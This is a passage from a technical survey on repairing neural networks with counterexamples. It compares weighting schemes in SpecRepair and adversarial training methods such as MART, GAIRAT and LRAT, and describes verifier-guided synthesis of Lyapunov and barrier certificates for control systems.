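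On ACAS Xu, *SpecRepair* and nRepair succeeded about equally often, but nRepair was far faster and *SpecRepair* preserved the old network far better. nRepair is designed to preserve only the advised action, not the scores. The scores shifted by a median of 1,996 with nRepair and 0.1 with *SpecRepair*, in the networks' own units.

All 28 of *SpecRepair*'s successes concern property 2. No method repaired any of the other three instances: one network that broke property 7, one that broke property 8, and one that had to satisfy five properties at once. The last was the only ACAS Xu case in which the weights had to balance counterexamples to different properties, and *SpecRepair* timed out on it. The aircraft results therefore provide little evidence on whether doubling can achieve that balance. The repairs of 10 and 25 digit images at a time are better evidence, since 13 of those 14 succeeded,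 though with lower accuracy.

Retraining time also differs greatly between tasks. On ACAS Xu, the median repair took 13 seconds to correct counterexamples and 265 seconds for verification. On MNIST, it took 161 seconds to correct counterexamples and less than one second for verification. A starting weight that saves a few training runs would hardly shorten repairs on ACAS Xu but could shorten those on MNIST considerably. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues do not report how many doublings the repairs needed.

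Bauer-Marquart and colleagues ran DL2 with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. It repaired ten digit images with at least one of these weights, but no single weight worked for more than six: 0.2 worked for six, 0.5 for three, 0.01 for two, 0.05 for one and 0.1 for none. (Two images worked at two weights.) On CIFAR10, where DL2 was much more successful, accuracy was typically higher at 0.01 than at 0.5 for images where both runs finished. For the first image, it was 64.7% at 0.01 and 60.4% at 0.5.

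However, the doubling rule should not get all the credit for *SpecRepair*'s lead over DL2. DL2 also uses a built-in loss that may not suit the aircraft task, and it trains for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping when the counterexamples are gone.

The CIFAR10 accuracies are also hard to interpret because both methods raised the network's accuracy, which was only 58.6% before repair. The additional training on the original images probably caused the increase, and would have raised accuracy even without any penalty. Isolating the side effects of the repair would require comparing the repaired network with one that had the same extra training but no counterexamples.

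### What agreement with the old network measures

For the ACAS Xu repairs, *SpecRepair* trains on inputs drawn uniformly at random, with the old network's outputs as the correct answers, and measures accuracy in the same way. The resulting 99.5% is agreement with the old network, so it doesn't distinguish improvements from mistakes. The comparison also puts nRepair at a disadvantage because nRepair, unlike *SpecRepair*, wasn't trained to preserve the old network's behaviour on this kind of input.

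Even so, the figure does show side effects. If the samples cover the networks' full input range, only about 0.02% of them fall in property 2's input set, so a repair that changes the advice on 0.5% of inputs changes it almost entirely outside the region it was meant to correct. Inside that region, the repair may not need to change the advice, because property 2 concerns the action with the highest score and the system advises the one with the lowest.

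The measure can miss failures in small but important regions. Property 3 covers an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 distance units away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft at speed. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" there. About one random input in 40 million falls in this region, so a uniform sample of ordinary size would contain none. A repair of property 2 could therefore break property 3 and still score 99.5%. The remedy is to include property 3 in the specification or to run the verifier on it afterwards. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues included it in their five-property instance, which timed out, and they don't report running the verifier on it for the 28 repaired networks.

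The sampled data can also work against the repair. Any training inputs in property 2's region are labelled with the old network's scores, including the faulty ones, so the ordinary loss reinforces the behaviour that the penalty is meant to remove. Neither paper mentions removing these inputs from the training sample. If they stay in, the penalty needs a higher weight to overcome them.

One of the 28 successes was N₂,₇, which ended with 14.5% agreement. Boetius and colleagues later found the same agreement after repairing it with *SpecRepair*'s own falsifier. They had lowered the starting weight to 1/16, so lowering the weight did not prevent the damage.

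The lower starting weight may have helped other networks. Of the 28 networks that both papers repaired with this falsifier, 17 had higher accuracy in the later paper, nine had the same accuracy and two had lower accuracy. The gains were mostly below one percentage point, and the largest loss was three points, on N₄,₉. But Boetius and colleagues had also improved the software and measured accuracy on a grid without counterexamples, so the starting weight is only one possible cause. Their advice to match the starting weight to the size of the violations remains untested.

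### Weights that can fall, and repair without weights

No repair paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare doubling the weights with another way of adapting them, but recent work on other constrained training problems offers alternatives.

The augmented Lagrangian method adds a linear term to the squared penalty. After each training run, the weight on this term, called the multiplier, increases in proportion to the remaining violation. In the one-parameter example, training minimises θ² + λ(1 − θ) + μ(1 − θ)², and λ then rises by 2μ(1 − θ). With μ fixed at 1 and λ starting at 0, θ goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approaches 1, while λ approaches 2. With the squared penalty alone, μ would have to keep growing to bring θ towards 1. A safety margin would still be necessary, since even a tiny violation breaks the requirement.

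*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, applies this method to a problem in which no fixed weight gives the desired trade-off. Gradient descent on the loss plus a fixed multiple of the constraint ends at one extreme or the other, and adjusting the multiplier without the squared term makes training oscillate, whereas the augmented Lagrangian converges. The objection to fixed weights applies less to *SpecRepair*, whose penalty is zero once a requirement is met, so exceeding the requirement brings no further reward.

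Some versions of the method also raise μ steadily up to a cap. *Conditionally adaptive augmented Lagrangian method for physics-informed learning* (2025), which concerns networks trained to obey physical equations, notes that a suitable cap depends on the problem and is often hard to choose. It therefore uses a rule that can leave μ unchanged. *SpecRepair* already applies a similar rule to each counterexample separately, but without a cap.

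Weights can also decrease again during training. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) adjusts vectors that change a language model's behaviour, under limits on how much of the intended effect they may lose and how many harmless requests the model may refuse. After every training step, each limit's weight rises if the vector exceeds the limit and falls if the vector stays within it. The weights usually stabilised, and the results came close to meeting the limits, though the method does not guarantee this. In network repair, such a rule would lower the weights of corrected counterexamples, which might reduce side effects but could also let the network violate the property on those counterexamples again.

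*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) repairs controllers without using weights. The controllers divide a system's possible states into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. If an analysis of future states finds a possible safety violation, the method looks for a safer action in the failing cell. If none exists, it tries to intervene one time step earlier. Each repair becomes a constraint that the new controller must satisfy exactly, so when two constraints require different actions in the same cell, the method has to resolve the conflict rather than weigh one violation against the other.

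Kresse and colleagues proved that this procedure always ends, though it may end without a repair, and used it to repair unsafe controllers in three simulated control tasks. In controllers built as logic circuits, the patch changes actions only in the chosen cells. The ACAS Xu networks have no such cells to patch. Every input passes through the same weights, so a correction at one point can change the advice at many others.

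## Weighting adversarial examples by difficulty in image classifiers

*SpecRepair* doubles a counterexample's weight only after training has failed to correct it. Researchers who train image classifiers to withstand small changes to their inputs have often set weights in advance instead, based on how difficult each example is for the current network. Two schemes from 2020, MART and GAIRAT, put more weight on difficult examples, and their papers reported large gains. Under stronger attacks, GAIRAT lost its advantage and MART did worse than a method without difficulty weights. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to limit the influence of the hardest examples.

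### A new search for every batch

Adversarial training is a repair loop that keeps no list. As in *SpecRepair*'s image repairs, the label must stay the same when pixels change by up to ε (usually 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR10), but here the requirement covers every training image. Training works through the images in small batches. For each image in a batch, PGD takes about ten steps that raise the loss, and the network then makes one weight update on the altered images. When the same image comes up again, PGD searches afresh, because the network has changed. In symbols, training tries to

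minimise (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(net_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with the maximum over all changes δ no larger than ε.

The cross-entropy loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label yᵢ. Every image has the same weight, 1/n. If the network still classifies an image correctly after all ten PGD steps, training uses the last altered image even though it is not a counterexample.

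Researchers measure robustness as the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. They don't run a verifier at any point, so a weak attack can make the network seem more robust than it is.

### MART: more weight on images the network gets wrong

An image classifier misclassifies some training images even before any attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested how much these images matter in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR10 with ordinary adversarial training, after which it misclassified 13% of the training images. They then retrained it several times, treating either this group or an equally large group of correctly classified images differently from the rest.

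"Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples" (Wang et al., 2020) compared how misclassified and correctly classified training images affect robustness. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed by PGD during training reduced robustness drastically, while doing the same to the correctly classified group made little difference. For the misclassified images, the choice of loss mattered more than the strength of the attack. Replacing PGD with a weak one-step attack on them hardly affected robustness, but changing their loss affected it a lot.

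Their method, MART, therefore changes the loss. With x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and p_k for the probability the network gives to label k, the loss on one image is

BCE(x′) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x)),

where BCE(x′) = −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max p_k(x′)), with the maximum over the wrong labels. BCE is cross-entropy plus a term that penalises confidence in the strongest wrong label. KL measures how far the attack has moved the network's probabilities, and it is zero if they haven't moved. The difficulty weight is 1 − p_y(x). If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original image, the weight is 0.1, and if it gives 0.2, the weight is 0.8. The same shift in probabilities then costs eight times as much. The BCE term has no such weight, so even the easiest image stays in training.

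Wang and colleagues tested MART on a large network, WideResNet-34-10. At the end of training, its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 57.39%, compared with 49.31% for ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 84.17% compared with 87.30%. MART kept most of its lead under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which tries to raise the score of the highest-scoring wrong label above that of the correct one, with 54.53% accuracy compared with 48.47%. Removing only the difficulty weight from the loss reduced robustness under PGD.

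### GAIRAT: more weight on images that fall quickly

Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, measured difficulty by the attack itself. Their method, GAIRAT, counts how many PGD steps it takes before the network misclassifies an image. This count, κ, is a rough stand-in for the image's distance from the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the network's answer changes. Training minimises

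Σᵢ ωᵢ · ℓ(net_θ(xᵢ′), yᵢ) / Σⱼ ωⱼ, with ω = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

where K is the maximum number of steps. (This λ shifts the weighting curve and has nothing to do with MART's.) In the main experiments K was 10 and λ was 0. An image that falls after three steps then gets a weight of (1 + tanh 2)/2 = 0.982, while one that falls after seven gets 0.018. In a batch of just these two images, the easier target would take 98% of the total weight. An image that survives all ten steps gets 0.00005, so training practically ignores it.

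The argument for such steep weights is based on the network's limited capacity. Networks that can fit every unaltered CIFAR10 image still make many errors on the altered training images after 100 passes through the data. As training continues, more images withstand the attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that these safe images outweigh the few vulnerable ones and cause robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images falls while robustness on training images keeps rising. They also argue that the loss alone can't identify the vulnerable images, because adversarial training teaches the network to prevent large losses. GAIRAT uses equal weights for the first half of training, since κ means little before the network has learned much.

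On WideResNet-32-10, another large network, GAIRAT's best version reached 57.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.96% for ordinary adversarial training. At the end of training, the figures were 53.76% and 46.73%. GAIRAT appeared to make the network much more robust than ordinary adversarial training did, with only about one point less accuracy on unaltered images.

### What stronger attacks found

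Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, made one change to PGD. They multiplied the network's logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities, by a positive number before calculating the loss. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network's answers are the same as before and any image that fools it this way is a real failure. But the attack steps go in a different direction. These are the accuracies on CIFAR10 at the end of training:

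| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | GAIRAT | GAIRAT, logits multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.73% | 53.76% | 43.89% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 5 random starts | 46.08% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

The column for ordinary training shows the usual attack without multiplied logits. GAIRAT's lead of seven points turned into a deficit of about three.

Multiplying the logits can help an attack. Suppose the correct label has a logit of 1, one rival has 0.9 and the other eight labels have 0. An attack on the cross-entropy loss pushes up each wrong label in proportion to its probability, so only 24% of the push goes to the rival, even though it has the closest logit to the correct label's. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the rival's share to 99.9%. PGD can therefore fail against a network with flat, unconfident outputs even when a successful adversarial example is close by.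 Researchers call this gradient masking, and Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's high scores to it.

Gao, Liu and colleagues retrained GAIRAT and compared it with ordinary adversarial training under three tests (*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, 2021). The most demanding was AutoAttack, a fixed set of different attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. The table includes LRAT, the correction Gao and colleagues proposed.

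| Network | Training | Unaltered images | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary adversarial | 82.88% | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 80.97% | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| ResNet-18 | LRAT | 82.80% | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Ordinary adversarial | 83.42% | 53.13% | 52.26% | 46.21% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | GAIRAT | 82.11% | 62.74% | 44.63% | 44.63% |
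| WideResNet-32-10 | LRAT | 83.02% | 55.01% | 53.72% | 46.13% |

On the smaller network, GAIRAT was five points ahead under PGD and 16 points behind under AutoAttack. On the larger one, it was nearly ten points ahead under PGD and about two behind under AutoAttack. The last figure is less certain because GAIRAT's C&W and AutoAttack entries for the larger network are identical, including their margins of error, which may be a copying mistake. However, the drop under C&W appears on both networks.

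MART's record is less clear-cut. RST is a useful comparison because it trains on 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels but doesn't weight images by difficulty. When Wang and colleagues gave MART the same extra images, it was more accurate than RST under 20-step PGD, at 65.04% to 63.10%. But RST was more accurate under AutoAttack, at 59.53% to 56.29%, according to figures Zhang and colleagues took from the public AutoAttack rankings. The ranked MART network isn't quite the one Wang and colleagues tested, since its accuracy on unaltered images is 87.50% instead of 86.30%.

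MART also differs from RST in its BCE term, so the difficulty weights may not have caused the reversal. The reversal also doesn't show that MART lost its lead over ordinary adversarial training. It does show how hard such a weakness is to catch, since Wang and colleagues had checked for gradient masking in several ways. They confirmed that strong attacks succeeded more often than weak ones and that attacks with access to the network succeeded more often than attacks without it. They also ran a gradient-free attack, which did no better than PGD.

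### Why the neglected images failed

Gao and colleagues trace GAIRAT's failure to the images with low weights. About four-fifths of the training images had weights below 0.2, which in the formula above means they withstood at least six PGD steps. Because of these low weights, training did little to push the images further from the decision boundary. Their margins were large enough to withstand PGD's ten steps, but another attack could cross them by a different route.

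That is a problem because an image's difficulty depends on the attack. PGD lowers the probability of the correct label, while C&W minimizes the gap between the correct label and the most likely wrong one. Suppose one altered image has a probability of 0.40 on the correct label, with the rest spread evenly over nine others, and a second has 0.45 on the correct label and 0.44 on a single wrong one. The first is more vulnerable if we measure the probability of the correct label, but the second is far more vulnerable if we measure the gap, which is 0.01 instead of 0.33. Gao and colleagues ranked all 50,000 training images in both ways and found that the 10,000 most vulnerable under PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable under C&W.

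This account and gradient masking are compatible, but they call for different remedies. If the problem is neglected images, a minimum weight should help. If PGD misjudges which images are safe, training also needs a better search. Changing the search alone doesn't seem to be enough, because when Gao and colleagues used C&W in GAIRAT's training, accuracy under C&W still dropped in the same way. The mismatch between the training and test attacks therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the weighting rule is a likely cause.

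### The corrections

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that GAIRAT defends very well against PGD but not equally well against all attacks. In an appendix, they report that C&W cut the accuracy of both GAIRAT and ordinary adversarial training to around 40%, which they attribute to the mismatch between the two attacks. They consider it unrealistic to expect training against one attack to protect against all others.

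They also built a version that avoids the neglect. It adds GAIRAT's weights to RST and trains each image on two altered copies, with weight ω on the PGD copy and 1 − ω on the C&W copy. An image that PGD can't break therefore still counts in full, through its C&W copy. This version reached 59.64% under AutoAttack, a negligible gain of 0.11 points over RST without the weights (59.53%). Hitaj and colleagues stress that GAIRAT's published AutoAttack score of 59% came from this model with its extra data, so it doesn't measure GAIRAT trained on CIFAR10 alone.

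LRAT, which shares two authors with GAIRAT, guarantees each image a minimum total weight. It weights each altered copy by how vulnerable the copy is to the attack that made it. If those weights add up to less than a constant C, the original image receives the difference, so a safe image stays in training even when its altered copies count for little. Gao and colleagues say LRAT does better than both ordinary training and GAIRAT against attacks not used in training. The minimum weight removed the damage, but the remaining benefit was very small. Their C&W figures support the claim, as LRAT led ordinary training by 0.75 points on the smaller network and 1.46 on the larger. Under AutoAttack, LRAT was 0.03 points ahead on one and 0.08 behind on the other, well within the margins of error.

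### From stressing hard examples to softening them

The idea that images near the decision boundary deserve special treatment is still widespread. *Robust Alignment* (2026) says many mainstream methods focus on these images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) traces the idea to a near-consensus that networks don't learn hard adversarial examples well enough, and disputes that consensus.

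Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, go further and argue that training on the hardest images does harm. They first show in a simple linear classifier that an attack increases the difficulty of hard images more than that of easy ones. For instance, with the usual logistic loss, an image one unit from the boundary has an error of 0.27, and an attack that moves the image to the boundary raises its error to 0.50. The same attack raises the error of an image four units away only from 0.02 to 0.05.

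Lee and colleagues then tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR10 training images, ranked by how often the network misclassified them during adversarial training. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 100, accuracy on the hard images began to rise, accuracy on the easy images didn't change, and robustness on test images fell quickly. They conclude that the network was memorising the hard images' labels instead of learning anything that generalised. Removing those images for the rest of training raised test robustness.

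This explanation of robust overfitting is nearly the reverse of the one behind GAIRAT, in which the many safe images cause the problem. The evidence from Lee and colleagues seems stronger to the extent that GAIRAT's apparent fix relied on PGD scores that later attacks overturned. Their explanation also points to a gap in GAIRAT's design, since a mislabelled or atypical image that the network always gets wrong has κ = 0 and so receives the highest possible weight. Zhang and colleagues mention that one might discard such outliers but say they didn't consider them.

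In MART's first experiment, robustness fell when Wang and colleagues stopped attacking the misclassified images. This appears to conflict with Lee and colleagues' result, but they could both be right because the experiments treated hard images differently. Wang and colleagues kept the misclassified images in training unaltered, so the network could still memorise their labels, while Lee and colleagues removed the hard images altogether, late in training.

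Because it's hard to choose a cutoff for removing images, Lee and colleagues keep them all and soften their labels. The target probability for "cat" might be 0.9 instead of 1, with the rest spread over the other labels, and harder images get softer labels. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) also adjusts labels rather than weights, to help the classes on which a network is least robust. The gap between training error and test error grew much less with its softened labels than with a method that acted on the examples themselves.

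Some new methods still use weights, but give harder examples less weight instead of more. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) draws several altered versions of an image and weights each in proportion to exp(−c · loss). With c = 1, a version with a loss of 3 counts about one-seventh as much as one with a loss of 1. The aim is a network that withstands most perturbations, rather than the worst one. This suits a requirement stated as a probability, but not a specification that must hold for every input.

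Testing has changed too. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), which weights examples while a network learns from a more robust one, reports accuracy under PGD, C&W and AutoAttack. When its main setting put too much emphasis on unaltered images, accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack dropped together. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have revealed this problem, although it did not reveal the one with GAIRAT.

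### When a fix carries over to other searches

In an experiment with rendered images, training against one attack did protect against others, contrary to what GAIRAT's failure might suggest. In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) looked for failures by changing the scene instead of the pixels. Their classifier, VGG-16, had to recognise 3D models of objects such as airplanes and buses. They used a differentiable renderer, which can calculate how each pixel changes when the scene does, to follow gradients back to properties of the scene, chiefly the object's rotation.

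They adapted three pixel attacks to this task: an iterated gradient-sign method (si-FGSM), a variant of PGD (sGD) and C&W (sCW). They added the counterexamples from one method at a time to the training data and retrained the network. Then they ran all three methods again on each retrained network to make new counterexamples. Accuracy was as follows:

| Counterexamples added to training | Original images | New si-FGSM | New sGD | New sCW |
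|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 54.7% | 68.5% | 48.3% |
| si-FGSM | 97.8% | 79.7% | 87.1% | 81.9% |
| sGD | 97.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 79.7% |
| sCW | 99.1% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 87.9% |

Every kind of retraining raised accuracy against every search method, by between 18 and 40 points. Matching the training method to the test method wasn't an advantage. Networks retrained on sCW counterexamples did better against si-FGSM than networks retrained on si-FGSM counterexamples. Counterexamples that had fooled the original network more often weren't always better training data. The sCW counterexamples had fooled it most often, but si-FGSM had fooled it more often than sGD, and retraining on sGD still gave better results than retraining on si-FGSM in two of the three tests.

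The results of Jain and colleagues mostly don't conflict with those for GAIRAT, because the experiments measure gains over different baselines. Jain and colleagues started from a network with no protection, while GAIRAT's gain was measured against ordinary adversarial training. The protection from ordinary adversarial training also carries over between attacks. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples lost only 1.4 points when the test changed from PGD to C&W. GAIRAT's additional gain over that training did not carry over. Jain and colleagues also didn't reduce the weight of examples that their search found safe, so there was no large group of neglected images for another method to exploit.

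The searches were probably more alike, too. All three followed gradients through the same renderer and altered the same few properties of the scene, so they may well have found overlapping failures. A pixel attack on a CIFAR10 image can change 3,072 numbers independently, which leaves far more room for one method to find what another missed. AutoAttack deliberately combines different kinds of attack, and the rendering experiment had no test as varied as that. (A later comparison of sampling methods on a road-scene detector asks a similar question.)

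The experiment also shows why the new counterexamples were necessary. Jain and colleagues also tested the retrained networks on counterexamples made against the original network. The network retrained on si-FGSM classified 93.6% of these old si-FGSM counterexamples correctly, but only 79.7% of the new ones made against the retrained network.

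## Several counterexamples per round in the training of control certificates

Repair of the aircraft networks usually added one counterexample per round for each property. Researchers who train control certificates use the same loop, but some add 20 or more points for every counterexample the verifier finds. Extra points are easy to obtain because the conditions on a certificate apply at every state of the system, so any state near a counterexample can serve as training data without a correct answer attached.

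### What a certificate proves

A control certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state of a controlled system, such as the position and velocity of a spacecraft. If V meets certain conditions at every state, we can prove the system stable or safe without simulating its motion.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a rest point. V must be zero at the rest point and positive at every other state, and it must fall as the system moves. V works like energy, in that a system that always loses energy eventually comes to rest. If f(x) is the system's velocity at state x, V changes at the rate V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x). This rate depends only on the state, so a verifier can check it without following the system through time. The smaller of V(x) and −V̇(x) can serve as the satisfaction function, but here a value of zero also counts as a violation.

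A barrier function proves that a system is safe because its value is below a threshold at every starting state, above it at every unsafe state, and never crosses the threshold as the system moves. In 2021, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate trained neural barrier functions with a verifier in the loop.

### Two counterexamples in three rounds

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, demonstrate the loop on a system with two variables, which change at the rates

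ẋ = −x + xy and ẏ = −y.

The aim is to prove that the system is stable within a circle of radius 100 around the origin. The network has two hidden units that square their inputs, so it computes V = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)². V can't be negative, so the difficulty is making V̇ negative.

1. Training starts with random points in the circle and finds weights that satisfy the conditions at all of them. The verifier, a solver called Z3, then holds the weights fixed and finds a state where V doesn't fall.
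2. That state joins the samples and training resumes. The conditions now hold at every sample, but Z3 finds a violation at a different state.
3. After training with this second counterexample, Z3 proves that no violations remain.

A simpler version of the problem shows how much the location of a counterexample can matter. One function this network can represent is V = x² + c·y², for which V̇ = 2x²(y − 1) − 2cy². V̇ is negative at a state with y ≠ 0 only if c exceeds x²(y − 1)/y², and c = 2,500 is enough for the whole circle. Suppose that c starts at 1 and training raises it only as far as the listed states require:

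| Counterexample (x, y) | c must exceed |
|---|---|
| (10, 5) | 16 |
| (10.1, 5) | 16.3 |
| (81.6, 57.7) | 113 |
| (99.97, 2) | 2,498 |

The first two rows show how the loop could move slowly through a long series of neighbouring counterexamples. The third row is the most-violating counterexample when c = 1, but correcting it leaves c far too low. Correcting the last row, a milder violation, almost solves the problem.

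### Twenty random neighbours

In their experiments, Abate and colleagues add each counterexample together with 20 random points from its neighbourhood. The three-round example leaves out these extra points, which don't have to violate either Lyapunov condition. Z3 checks the two conditions separately and can return a counterexample to each, so a round adds 21 or 42 points.

Abate and colleagues worry that a network trained on one or two new points at a time will overfit them, which often leads to long sequences of counterexamples close together. In the simplified problem, adding points near each counterexample would shorten such a sequence. Points within one unit of (10, 5) can raise c to about 20 in a single round. But these points alone cannot bring c close to 2,500, which requires a counterexample from another part of the circle.

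Neighbours also add weight, as near-duplicates did in the aircraft repairs. For each sampled state, the training loss is

L(V̇ + 0.01) + L(−V + 0.01), where L(p) = p if p is positive and L(p) = a·p otherwise,

with a a small positive constant. A counterexample and its 20 neighbours can therefore pull on the network about 21 times as hard as a single sample. *SpecRepair*'s penalty drops to zero once a counterexample meets the requirement, but this loss keeps a slight pull, because lowering V̇ further still reduces it. The 0.01 is a safety margin of the kind that can help a repair loop to end.

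Apart from the example, Abate and colleagues report running times, not the number of rounds. The benefit of saving a round varies greatly between systems. For the system above, with a circle of radius 500 and 50 hidden units, verification took 1.28 of 12.01 seconds, so fewer verifier calls would save little time. For a system with three variables, verification took 33.11 of 33.27 seconds, so fewer calls could save most of the running time.

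They don't compare training with and without neighbours, so the benefit is plausible but not shown. A useful test would compare three versions: one counterexample with a weight of 21, one counterexample with 20 neighbours, and 21 counterexamples from different places. The first two would have the same total weight but differ in the variety of nearby points, and the last two would differ only in where the points are.

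### Docking a spacecraft

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) sample several points near each counterexample for the same reason. They don't say how many points they sample or give a separate weight for them. They weight the training condition on starting states by 1 and the condition that V must fall by 10, because the second is harder to satisfy.

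Their task is to steer one spacecraft towards another in two dimensions. It must reach a square 0.7 metres wide around the other craft, and its speed must stay below 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre of distance. The certificate has to prove both that the craft arrives and that it never enters an unsafe state. It does so with two thresholds, β and a slightly higher α:

- V is at most β at every starting state.
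- V is at least α at every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least a small fixed amount.

The craft can't enter an unsafe state, because V would have to rise to α. It also can't stay outside the goal forever, because V has a lower bound and can't keep falling by a fixed amount.

Mandal and colleagues train the certificate and the controller together until the training loss is zero, and then run the verifier Marabou. Because they train both, retraining can remove a violation by changing the certificate V or how the craft moves. An old counterexample remains useful after the controller changes, because training rechecks the conditions at that state with the new controller.

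They also fix V in advance at all goal states and all unsafe states. The second condition then holds automatically, and training and verification have less to do. They ran five trials for each starting area, with a limit of 12 hours per trial:

| Starting area | Verified | Rounds | Mean rounds | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 metres | 5 of 5 | 2–10 | 5.6 | 1.4 hours |
| 4 × 4 metres | 5 of 5 | 3–10 | 4.8 | 1.9 hours |
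| 6 × 6 metres | 2 of 5 | 2–3 | 2.5 | 1.8 hours |
| 8 × 8 metres | 0 of 5 | – | – | – |

The averages cover only successful trials, so the lower number of rounds for the 6 × 6 area doesn't mean the task was easier. Without the fixed values, only one trial succeeded, after eight rounds on the smallest area.

For larger areas, Mandal and colleagues train a series of certificates, each guiding the craft into the region that the previous one covers. A series of five covers a starting area of 22 × 22 metres. All five trials of the last certificate succeeded, in one to five rounds, and the fastest complete series took 5.7 hours.

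The number of rounds was again a poor predictor of running time. In two trials that built on the same first certificate, the second certificate took 10,258 seconds over three rounds in one trial and 6,048 seconds over four rounds in the other.

It's unclear how much the neighbouring points contributed to any of these results. Mandal and colleagues' comparisons isolate the benefit of fixing V in advance but not the effect of sampling near a counterexample. They also cut the learning rate for retraining to a fiftieth of its initial value, partly to prevent overfitting to the counterexamples. The evidence comes from a single system, so it's unknown whether the method works as well on others.

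### Counterexamples from separate regions

A verifier can return many counterexamples in one pass if it checks different parts of the state space separately. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, do this for systems whose equations are unknown. They can measure the system's velocity at any state, and they assume that the velocity changes by at most L per unit of distance.

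If the velocity at a sampled state x̄ is ȳ, then at a nearby state x

V̇(x) ≤ ∇V(x)·ȳ + ‖∇V(x)‖·L·‖x − x̄‖.

The first term estimates V̇ from the sample, and the second allows for the largest possible error. Suppose the estimate is −1 throughout the neighbourhood, the slope of V has length 2, and L is 10. The upper bound is then −1 plus 20 times the distance, so V must fall at every state less than 0.05 from the sample.

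For systems with two variables, Hsieh and colleagues divide the region into triangles with a sample at each corner. A triangle passes if, at every state inside it, the bound from at least one corner is negative. In each triangle that fails, they measure the velocity at a new state. If V doesn't fall there, the state is a real counterexample and training produces another V. Otherwise the triangle was too large for a proof, and the new sample divides it into smaller ones. The verifier can check triangles in parallel and doesn't have to recheck those that passed and haven't changed.

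This method puts samples where they are needed for a proof. Fewer than 500 samples were enough for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two variables, while an earlier method with evenly spaced samples needed nine million. The first candidate for V was valid, so there was no retraining and the saving came entirely from verification.

Other systems needed several candidates. On one polynomial system with two variables and a region of radius 5, Hsieh and colleagues needed seven candidates and 1,090 training samples, or roughly 180 new samples between one candidate and the next. Some of these samples came from triangles that were too large, not from real counterexamples. On a system with three variables and a region of radius 10, they needed five candidates and 25,486 samples. Every successful run on the polynomial test set needed at most seven candidates.

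They didn't repeat the runs with one counterexample per round. Many of the samples were probably redundant for training. Their V is a quadratic function, not a neural network, and has only three coefficients to adjust when the system has two variables. A few well-placed constraints might have been enough to find valid coefficients.

### Choosing a central candidate

Another possible reason for the small number of rounds is the way Hsieh and colleagues choose V. Each sample adds a constraint that rules out some values of V's parameters. From the values that remain, their method picks a central point, the one that maximises the sum of the logarithms of its distances from all the constraints, whereas ordinary training might stop at the edge. If the verifier rejects a central candidate, even a mild counterexample rules out a large share of the remaining values.

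Suppose a number c lies between 0 and 10,000, only values of 9,000 or more are valid, and each counterexample shows that c is too low. A method that always picks the middle of the remaining range would try 5,000, 7,500, 8,750 and 9,375. It would finish after three counterexamples, even if each one ruled out only the value just tried and everything below it. First-found counterexamples could keep the loop described by Boetius and colleagues from ever finishing because its training moved only as far as each counterexample required.

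Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, use a related idea with one counterexample per round. They look for a V such that, at every state, some permitted control input lowers V, so finding V also provides a way to control the system. When the verifier finds a state where a candidate fails, an existing but slower controller supplies an input for that state. This example rules out the failed candidate and a set of related functions. They prove that the loop ends after finitely many rounds if the learner chooses its candidates suitably, so guaranteeing that it ends doesn't require several counterexamples per round.

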